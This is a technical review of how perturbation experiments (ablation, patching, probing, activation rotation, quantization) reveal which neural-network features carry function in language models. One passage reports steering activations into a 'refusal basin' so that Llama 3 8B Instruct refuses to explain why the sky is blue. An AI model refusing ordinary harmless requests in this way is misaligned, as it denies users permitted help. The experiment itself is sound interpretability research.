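# Robustness to Perturbation as Evidence of Which Neural Network Features Carry Function

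## Two ways of arguing from robustness to function

Researchers often damage artificial neural networks on purpose. They add noise to the numbers inside a network, round those numbers, delete connections or switch off single components, and record what the network can still do. From the results they infer which internal parts produce its behaviour. Neuroscientists have reasoned this way from brain lesions for much longer, but the experiments are far easier in artificial networks because an experimenter can inspect and overwrite every number. Such experiments now supply much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour.

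Any deliberate change of this sort is a perturbation. Inferring function from perturbations is harder than it looks, because people sometimes treat robustness as a sign that a feature matters and sometimes as a sign that it does not.

### What there is to damage

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. The network's layers run in order, and each one multiplies the activations it receives by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

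Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 represents the input tokens and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. An experimenter can therefore delete one term and leave the others in place, at least until later layers respond to the change. The sum also makes persistence cheap. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later one happens to cancel it, whether or not anything ever uses it.

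A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. Features seldom line up with single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. (Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can end up with mixed responses even when there is room for one feature each.) To pull the directions apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder or SAE. It turns an activation vector h into a long list z of mostly zero entries, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few active ones, each of which stands for one direction in a large dictionary. Training minimises

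‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

so the SAE pays for inaccuracy and, at a rate λ, for activity in the list. Each dictionary direction is then a candidate feature that someone can remove and test.

Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. Under the weaker usage, a network can represent a feature that has no effect, so people run these experiments to find out whether a given feature has one.

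### Survival and sensitivity

Suppose someone adds noise to every activation in an image classifier and can still identify the direction that represents wheels, though most other structure is gone. One could argue that the wheel direction matters, because training would be unlikely to make it so robust if it had no function. In this argument from survival, the researcher perturbs the whole network, observes a representation, and treats its robustness as evidence that it matters.

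Now suppose the experimenter deletes only the wheel direction. If the classifier still recognises cars, the natural conclusion is that it did not need the direction for that, whereas failure would suggest that it did. This is the argument from sensitivity, in which the experimenter damages one part of the network and observes its behaviour, and robustness is evidence that the behaviour does not depend on that part.

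*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), describes both kinds of result. When researchers deleted increasing numbers of neurons from image classifiers, networks that had learned to handle new images kept their accuracy for longer than networks that had memorised the training set. This suggested that robustness was a sign of having learned something real. In the same experiments, researchers also deleted neurons one at a time. Most of these deletions hardly changed accuracy, and here robustness suggested that the deleted neuron did not matter much. Neurons that responded selectively to one class of image were barely more important than the rest.

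Each reading is reasonable by itself, but together they have an awkward consequence. The better a network withstands deletions, the fewer of its parts count as important under the argument from sensitivity, even though it may do the task just as well or better.

### Measuring the effect of removing a part

The usual way to make "matters" precise is to replace a part's output with an uninformative value, an operation called ablation, and measure the change. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the effect as a gap in expected loss. For a model M and a set of parts S,

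Δ(S) = E[L(M without S, M)] − E[L(M, M)].

Here E is an average over inputs from a chosen task, and the loss L measures how far one output is from another. If L is the KL divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions in nats, the second term is zero and Δ(S) is the average distance the ablation moves the model's predictions. Some researchers instead compare the outputs with the correct answers. This measures how much the part contributes to the model's competence, which can differ from how much it contributes to the model's actual behaviour, including its mistakes.

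S is necessary for a behaviour if Δ(S) is large, so that the behaviour fails without it. S is sufficient if ablating everything except S preserves the behaviour. Two parts are redundant if each can produce the behaviour without the other, so removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect. In real networks, all of these properties come in degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold.

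### Three small examples

Suppose an output y depends on two inputs, a and b, which both equal 1. Removing an input means setting it to 0. The table gives the resulting drop in y.

| Output | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y = a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y = a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the output is the maximum of the two inputs, removing either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests one input at a time will conclude that neither does anything. But removing both takes the output to 0, and each input is sufficient while neither is necessary. When the output is the product, removing either input takes it to 0, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. The two single effects then sum to twice the effect of removing both. Single effects sum to the joint effect only when the inputs are added,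 so treating a list of importance scores as shares of credit assumes that the network is adding.

Philosophers call the first pattern overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it. The same thing can happen in a network when two neurons feed a third and either one alone would drive it nearly to its maximum. Removing one of them then barely changes the third neuron's activation. It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can still be detected individually. Researchers had by then documented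 a similar case, backup heads, which take over when another head fails.

One response is to tighten the definition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls a part causally unimportant to the extent that one can ablate it without changing the output, which turns the argument from sensitivity into a definition. It also requires that the output stay the same when one ablates any combination of the unimportant parts, fully or partially. By this standard, at least one of the two inputs to the maximum must count as important, but the example doesn't determine which.

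Testing parts jointly takes a lot of computation, however. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used in such experiments, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Mueller recommends greedy searches over sets of components, as well as the reverse intervention of injecting a high activation into a component that is normally quiet on the input and checking whether the behaviour appears.

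Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat the maximum and the product as OR and AND gates and show that the inputs a patching test detects depend on its direction. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean one ("noising") tests which activations are necessary to maintain the model's behaviour, while copying from the clean prompt into the corrupted one ("denoising") tests which are sufficient to restore it. Noising detects both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that, for circuits composed of AND, OR and additive gates, neither direction alone recovers every kind of gate.

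A component can also be enough to restore the answer without performing the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" forward one position, and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean value alone recovers the answer, but only because that value already includes the information the head copied.

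The remaining example, which concerns the argument from survival, starts from a tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) that adds three digits i, j and k. Its hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. The first unit therefore holds i + j perfectly but has no effect on the output. If we multiply that unit's incoming weights by 100, the output stays the same. If we then add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every hidden unit, we can still recover i + j to within about 0.05, but the network's answer, a number between 0 and 27, is typically off by several. Rounding every hidden unit to the nearest ten, instead of adding noise, leaves the first unit unchanged and ruins the answer. Ranking the units by survival would put the first unit at the top, even though its Δ is zero whatever value replaces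 it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Geiger and colleagues devised that network to make a point about probing, the most common method for finding out what a network represents. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the general point that "potential use does not strictly entail actual use".

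The gap is wide in trained networks too. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge how two sentences relate logically. Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested. But when the researchers swapped activations between inputs, only a few of those locations affected the answer as that relation should.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causal effect in both directions. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes on the tokens covering a shape recovered the total count with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement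 changed the prediction. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting information from the shape tokens in the middle layers and has finished by the final layers, so the information remaining on those tokens is no longer used. The percentages come from one model on synthetic images and may not hold for others, but one counterexample is enough to show that decodability does not guarantee function.

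For language models, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two at the level of SAE features. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements wrongly, took an existing probe for truth, and ranked the model's SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between True and False responds to them. The top 200 features on each list had 22 in common. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. Some of the gap between shared and probe-only features comes from selection, since the shared features were chosen partly for their effect on the output. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12.2 versus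 8.5 percent. The stronger evidence is that the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as far as the shared features did, but shifted the answers less.

A researcher can turn a probe into a causal test by deleting what it found. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, subtracts from each activation vector its component along the probe's direction w,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

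and checks whether the task suffers. If it does, that is evidence that the model was using the information, provided the deletion did not take other information with it. If nothing happens, the model may never have used the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere, which is the maximum function again.

### What each argument needs

The argument from survival needs separate evidence that something downstream uses the surviving representation, because survival alone doesn't show this. It also needs a form of damage that does not simply favour whatever is large. The behaviour should survive along with the representation. If the network can no longer do the task while the representation is intact, the representation was at least not sufficient for the task.

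In the argument from sensitivity, a null result is weak evidence that a component is dispensable unless there is a good case against hidden redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice in which activity in a motor area predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, the pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced it in both, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. From the one-sided test alone, someone arguing from survival would have called the activity pattern important, and someone arguing from sensitivity would have called the silenced hemisphere dispensable. The two tests together showed that the hemispheres are partly redundant and that each can restore the pattern in the other.

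A positive result depends on how realistic the perturbation was. Li and Janson point out that replacing a part's output deletes information, as intended, but may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then receive combinations that never arose in training, and the output can collapse for that reason alone. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of replacement value. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts the bird's singing at once, whereas a permanent lesion to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so its immediate effect overstates the region's own contribution.

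Both kinds of result hold only for the inputs tested. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that detects that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require one. A null result for such a component is therefore not evidence about whether the model needs it. Narrow data can also make components appear redundant. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which raise the activation of a third that predicts the names of countries. If every test question contains both kinds of term, either neuron looks dispensable. Adding questions with only one kind would show that the two neurons have different functions.

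## Adding noise to activations

Researchers can test a direction in a network without deleting anything, by pushing an activation vector slightly along that direction and measuring how much the later layers' activations change. In language models, even a surprisingly large push can have little effect on later activations, and how large it can be depends on the direction. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has tried to use these differences to find out which directions the models compute with.

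### Rotating an activation

The experimenter runs a short text through the model and records the residual-stream vector a at the last token, after one of the first layers. They choose a direction d, rotate a towards it by a small angle, replace a with the rotated vector and run the remaining layers. Then they measure how far a late-layer activation has moved, or the KL divergence between the new predictions and the old ones. Repeating this with larger angles gives a curve of effect against angle.

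Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write the rotated vector as

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖,

where α is the angle and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. The vector keeps its length, so any effect comes from its direction. The push is still a real displacement: a rotation by α moves the vector 2 sin(α/2) times its own length, which is 0.17 at 10°, 0.68 at 40° and 1.41 at 90°.

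Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this test on GPT-2 small with ten-token pieces of web text. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, and they named this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL divergence rose immediately. So the plateau appears around the activations that text produces, but not everywhere in activation space.

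If nearly every small perturbation leaves the output unchanged, finding no effect in one direction is almost no evidence about that direction. The experimenter has to increase the perturbation to the edge of the plateau, where the output starts to change, and compare how far away that edge is in different directions.

### Why a network might suppress small changes

The motivation came from a theory of superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how a network could compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Suppose each feature j is either on (f_j = 1) or off (f_j = 0) and has a direction φ_j of length 1, and the activation is the sum of the directions that are on. Projecting the activation onto the direction of feature i gives

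φ_i · a = f_i + Σ f_j (φ_i · φ_j), summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from every other active feature, which occurs because the directions are not quite at right angles. With k active features and random directions in d dimensions, the interference is typically about √(k/d), as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*.

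GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Suppose it held 20,000 features in random directions, with 30 of them on. The typical interference would be 0.2 against a signal of 1, so any single reading would usually fall on the right side of 0.5. But about 110 of the features that are off would still read above 0.5 by chance, and the next layer would compute with those false positives too. (A trained network may arrange its directions better than chance, and nobody knows the real number of features.)

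Hänni and colleagues construct a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron detects whether at least two features in some random subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair gives the AND of that pair. Each such layer adds some error, which can grow exponentially over many layers. So they follow each computing layer with an error-correcting layer, which takes the noisy vector and encodes the same features with much less interference. This lets a network of width d emulate circuits of width about d^1.5 (ignoring logarithmic factors), at depths where error would otherwise overwhelm the signal.

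A layer that cleans up in this way has to be nonlinear, because it must flatten a reading of 0.2 and preserve a reading near 1. It also flattens small pushes in any direction, as it would interference, which produces a plateau. How far the plateau extends depends on the direction. A random push is spread over thousands of features and leaves each one below its threshold, while a push of the same length along a single feature's direction goes entirely into that feature and crosses the threshold sooner. An equal mixture of two perpendicular feature directions falls in between, because each feature receives only about 71 percent of the push. The model should therefore be less robust along feature directions than along mixtures of them.

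The theorems concern very wide networks with on-off features, few of which are active at once. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights represents the ANDs of its inputs in a form that a linear probe can read. A probe may therefore decode a conjunction of two concepts that training had no reason to create and that no later layer uses.

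### GPT-2 and the choice of baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel needed feature directions to test for sensitivity, but no verified list existed. Instead, they perturbed one real activation towards another, reasoning that the two differ in perhaps a couple of hundred features rather than many thousands. For comparison, they perturbed towards an artificial vector with matching mean and covariance. Perturbations towards real activations left the plateau earlier, as the theory predicted. The researchers also tried completely random directions but rejected them as a baseline. These had far less effect than the covariance-matched directions, so almost any direction drawn from real data would look unusually sensitive by comparison.

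Lawrence Chan, who co-authored the theory, replied in the comments on the post that none of this required superposition. He assumed only that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and encodes information along particular directions. Many slightly different inputs call for the same answer. Changing the worked examples before an exam question, for instance, changes the activations a little but should not change the answer. A good model must therefore have plateaus around real activations, but it need not have them around vectors that no text produces. Direction matters because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to the ones the model reads, so a random push changes the values along those directions very little, while a push along one of them changes its value a lot.

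Heimersheim agreed that the results could not be used to distinguish superposition from its absence, and explained having assumed superposition in order to look for error correction. But even if a model ought to be insensitive to small changes, that doesn't explain how its layers achieve it. Heimersheim had also repeated the test with the perturbation at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random directions disappeared. The effect therefore had to arise in the layers between, not in the final conversion of activations into probabilities. Heimersheim concluded that some kind of error correction was still needed, though possibly something as simple as neurons that respond only above a threshold. The disagreement was mainly about how specific a theory the plateaus could support.

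The evidence on directions soon weakened for a different reason. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) noticed that moving from an activation x towards a target t means adding a multiple of t − x, which removes some of x as well as adding t. Part of the measured effect therefore came from losing features that had been active. They replaced t − x with the difference between two unrelated activations, neither of them x, and compared the versions at layer 6 on about two million tokens. For both real and artificial targets, directions that included −x changed the predictions more than directions that did not. Without −x, real and artificial directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the original post, reporting less confidence in the sensitive-directions result and attributing the gap largely to the baseline.

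The rotation formula depends only on d⊥, and subtracting x from t leaves d⊥ unchanged, so the flaw as stated applies to experiments that add the direction without fixing the vector's length. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the gap under rotation, so there may still be a real effect in GPT-2. But the comparison between real and artificial differences, which gave nearly equal results, is cleaner.

The new baseline also changed the standing of sparse autoencoders. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed the predictions much more than a random error of the same size, which had looked pathological. Against the better baseline most of the excess went away, though not equally at every layer. Individual SAE directions all had more effect than completely random directions, but whether they beat the better baseline depended on the type of SAE and on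 its sparsity. SAEs with fewer active entries per token gave more influential directions. End-to-end SAEs, whose training penalises changes in the model's output, should if anything have found the directions that matter most for the output, and they did no better than ordinary ones. (The same need for a fair control comes back with ablation.)

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE directions. How closely these resembled real activations in a sensitivity test depended on details such as the relative strengths of the active directions and the angles between them. But even the artificial activations that did well in that test lacked plateaus like those around real ones. If SAE directions were the units that a network error-corrects, one would expect a realistic combination of them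 to sit on a plateau. Either the SAE dictionary leaves something out or real combinations of features have structure that the artificial ones lack.

### Regions that form during training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in a straight line from one real activation to another, rather than pushing it in a chosen direction. One pair of activations came from the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same prompt with "in" as its last word, which the model continues with "a". For most of the way, the final-layer activation stayed close to its value for the first prompt. It then jumped close to its value for the second and stayed there. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final-layer activation changed almost evenly along the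 whole line.

They interpret this as a division of the residual stream into stable regions, with similar prompts in the same region and dissimilar ones in different regions. This interpretation is natural but goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the curves show change relative to the total, and an even curve shows only that the change is gradual. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions.

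Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were close to straight lines in randomly initialised models and sharpened during training, so the models learn stable regions rather than getting them from the architecture alone.

The stable regions are also coarse. Networks built from simple nonlinear neurons divide their activation space into a vast number of small polytopes, with a boundary wherever a neuron switches on or off. Moving between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. The mechanism that keeps the output steady must therefore work even when many individual neurons switch on or off. Janiak and colleagues saw similar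 behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they did not explain the exception. Later work did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large develop gradually across layers. Each layer flattens the plateau a little more and sharpens its edge, and the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement matters most. They also moved between two activations as before while holding the output of every attention block at its average over the path, which hardly changed the curves. When they held the MLP outputs at their averages instead, the plateaus disappeared completely.

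Attention could have produced flat stretches by itself, because it passes its scores through a softmax, which saturates at 0 and 1. The plateaus also persisted in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the operation that rescales each activation vector. However, that version was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2, so its MLPs may have learned to do something that normalisation used to do. At the edges of the plateaus, the MLPs respond much more strongly to small changes in their input.

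This fits the theory, in which MLP layers correct errors. It fits the explanation that neurons have thresholds equally well, so it doesn't settle the question that Heimersheim's reply to Chan left open.

### Comparing a direction with its mixtures

Comparing the raw sensitivity of different kinds of direction had failed on GPT-2, so a better test had to avoid that comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare each pair of directions with mixtures of the same two. For example, they measure whether the gender and wealth directions are each more sensitive than a blend of the two, rather than whether the gender direction is more sensitive than a random one.

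They used three kinds of candidate feature. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for 14 concepts such as sentiment and tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. MELBO directions come from a search, without labels, for the directions that change the later layers most. The SAE directions were the 33 most active ones in a published SAE for Gemma-2-9B. As controls they used completely random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (from principal component analysis, or PCA), and "random-difference" directions. The random-difference directions are the most important control after the trouble with GPT-2, because they are built like the contrastive ones but from randomly paired prompts, so they share the statistics of real activations and lack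 only a common concept.

In the main experiment, they perturbed Gemma-2-9B at layer 2, measured the change at the second-to-last residual-stream layer, and took the median over 30 short web prompts. They made the two directions in each pair perpendicular and found each direction's plateau-breaking angle, at which the response reaches half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. They set this threshold separately for each pair because some directions are up to 70 times as sensitive as others. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, with φ from 0° to 90°.

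To summarise the results they model the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(Σ w_i |f_i · v|^p),

where the f_i are the special directions, the weights w_i are their sensitivities, F is some function of one number, and p is the quantity of interest. If the pure directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, a mixture should break it at the angle α that satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

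This curve is a superellipse. When p is 2, it is a circle in the rescaled coordinates, and as p grows, it bulges towards a square. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes each direction's own sensitivity, so p measures only whether mixtures of the two directions are harder to break than either direction alone.

An exponent of 2 does not make feature directions stand out from mixtures of features, as error correction requires. For two perpendicular features of equal sensitivity, a push of fixed length towards any mixture gives cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the same as a push along either feature. More generally, with p = 2 the sum becomes vᵀAv for some matrix A, which has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions. Superposition requires more special directions than that. The problem remains even with few features. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the response is the same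 in every direction, and if they differ, some mixtures of the more sensitive features will provoke a stronger response than the least sensitive feature does. Exponents above 2 avoid this constraint. At infinity each feature would have its own independent threshold, which the authors consider unlikely in a real model.

The table lists the fitted exponents. Its last column, calculated from the superellipse for two equally sensitive directions, shows how much larger sin α must be before an equal mixture of the two breaks the plateau.

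| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

These effects are small. With fully independent thresholds, the extra push would be 41 percent, so the models are much closer to treating all mixtures alike than to having independent thresholds. But p for the contrastive directions is well above its value for every control, including the strictest. The MELBO result is less certain because its interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps the controls. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions step by step towards random ones, p fell steadily from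 about 2.4 to 2.0, as expected if p reflects closeness to something the model treats specially.

The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes of layer, threshold, text source and response measure. SAE directions were tested only in Gemma.

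Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they also checked the method on a toy network whose features are known by construction. The network is designed to correct errors in superposition. It has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with four to sixteen times as many features as neurons. True feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4, and p again fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from them. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, p was between 2.3 and 2.6. Contrastive directions only approximate the true features, so the paper treats the 2.3 found in language models as a likely lower bound. That is reasonable if language models correct errors feature by feature, but the toy network can't establish that they do. Its weights are random apart from two tuned scale factors, it uses an unusual activation function, and the paper relies little on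 its exact numbers.

They discuss two other explanations for the plateaus. The plateaus could reflect a general learned robustness unrelated to interference, perhaps in the form of broad basins that draw activations in. Or real activations might lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, with later layers moving vectors that leave the surface back onto it. In that case, fixed feature directions need not exist. Either explanation would still have to account for the difference between candidates and controls, and that difference would still show that the network treats some directions differently from others.

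Chan's objection applies here in a milder form. A network without superposition would also produce an exponent above 2 if it had a modest number of perpendicular features, each with its own threshold, and 33 directions fit easily into a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The result is evidence against a purely quadratic response and for privileged directions, but it doesn't show that there are more privileged directions than dimensions.

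Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for directions with the highest exponent p, to see whether this could find features without labelled data. They tentatively report that it does not work, because the search finds directions with a high exponent that do not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a feature, so the test is better at rejecting candidates than at confirming them. Even for a genuine feature, injecting the direction into unrelated prompts shows only that later layers would respond to it there, not that they rely on it in ordinary text.

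### Basins around real activations

In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues reported more support for the suggested broad basins in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They extended the rotation to a full circle passing through an activation, and fed every point on the circle into a block of layers. They then measured the speed of the output, which is how far it moves for each small step along the circle. Where the speed is low, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together. A basin is a stretch of low speed between two peaks in speed.

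In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, real activations lay in such basins. So did artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance, so a flat stretch is not necessarily a sign of something meaningful. When the circle passed through two activations and several layers, two real activations had a barrier of high speed between them, while two artificial ones generally shared a single basin. Barrier height alone was enough to tell real pairs from artificial ones, with a randomly chosen real pair having a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

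Finlayson and colleagues also found signs that the layers correct artificial activations and don't merely tolerate them. Real activations grow moderately in length from layer to layer. Artificial ones often shrank at first, then gradually reached the normal rate of growth over later layers. The researchers take this to mean that the model moves artificial activations towards regions where real ones lie. This evidence is only suggestive, because length is an indirect sign of position.

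Their best evidence that the basins affect behaviour comes from steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change what the model does. Llama 3 8B Instruct has two basins along the direction associated with refusing requests, one for compliant replies and one for refusals. Moving the activations of only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

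They then tested the prediction that, if steering works by moving an activation from one basin into another, the best strength should be the one that puts it at the bottom of the target basin, which will differ from token to token. They steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese and compared this rule with a single strength tuned in advance on Wikipedia text. On new Wikipedia text, the share of next tokens that were still not Chinese fell from 11.2 percent with the single strength to 10.6 percent with the rule. On other web text, it fell from 8.2 to 6.6 percent. Choosing the best strength for every token with hindsight would have given 3.9 percent there. The improvement is modest, but the basin's shape could be used to predict how far to push, which would be unlikely if the basin were a mere by-product of the geometry. The experiment does not depend on superposition, and a network that gave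 every feature its own dimension could have such basins too.

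## Quantization: rounding the weights

Quantization permanently perturbs all of a network's weights, whereas the noise experiments perturb a few activations on one text at a time. To save memory, engineers round each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid, so that it takes 8 or 4 bits to store instead of 16. They usually accept the result if the model performs about as well as before, so quantization also amounts to a very large robustness experiment.

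### The grid

For a block of weights w and N bits, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the simplest kind of rounding as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

The step Δ is the distance between neighbouring grid points. If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, 4-bit rounding has a step of 0.1, so weights of 0.71 and 0.74 both become 0.7. If fine-tuning had raised a weight from 0.71 to 0.74, rounding would erase the change. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, the two weights become 0.7125 and 0.7375, and most of the change remains.

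Rounding is a kind of weight noise that moves each weight by at most half a step. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, the typical error for a step of Δ is Δ/√12, or about 0.03 when Δ is 0.1. Removing one bit doubles the step. Unlike random noise, the error is determined by the weights, and every weight smaller in magnitude than half a step becomes zero.

Rounding can also enlarge a change. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.74 to 0.77, the weight goes from 0.7 to 0.8 after rounding to the nearest 0.1. Across many evenly spread weights, a change of 0.03 moves about three in ten by 0.1 and leaves the rest where they were. The average change is still 0.03, but it is concentrated in fewer weights.

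The largest weight in the block sets the step for all the others. If we add a weight of 3.2 to the example, the step becomes 0.4 and every weight smaller than 0.2 in magnitude rounds to zero. Large language models have extreme values, and a single one can greatly reduce the precision of the other weights in its block.

### Outlier dimensions and super weights

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, rounded both the weights and the activations of language models to 8 bits. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. With the simplest rounding method, the perplexity of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than that of a rounded model half its size. They traced the problem to a few outlier dimensions, in which activations were up to 20 times as large as in other dimensions. In a model with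 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six dimensions. When they kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and rounded the rest with a finer scheme, the larger model's perplexity returned to 12.45.

They also set these dimensions, at most seven per model, to zero. This raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent and cut the average share of attention that went to the most attended token from about 40 to about 20 percent. Setting seven random dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 0.1 percent.

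Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case in Llama-7B. Removing a single weight from the output matrix of an early MLP cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1 to 35.1 percent and raised perplexity on web text from 7.1 to 764. Removing 7,000 of the largest other weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They called such weights super weights and found no more than six in any model they examined.

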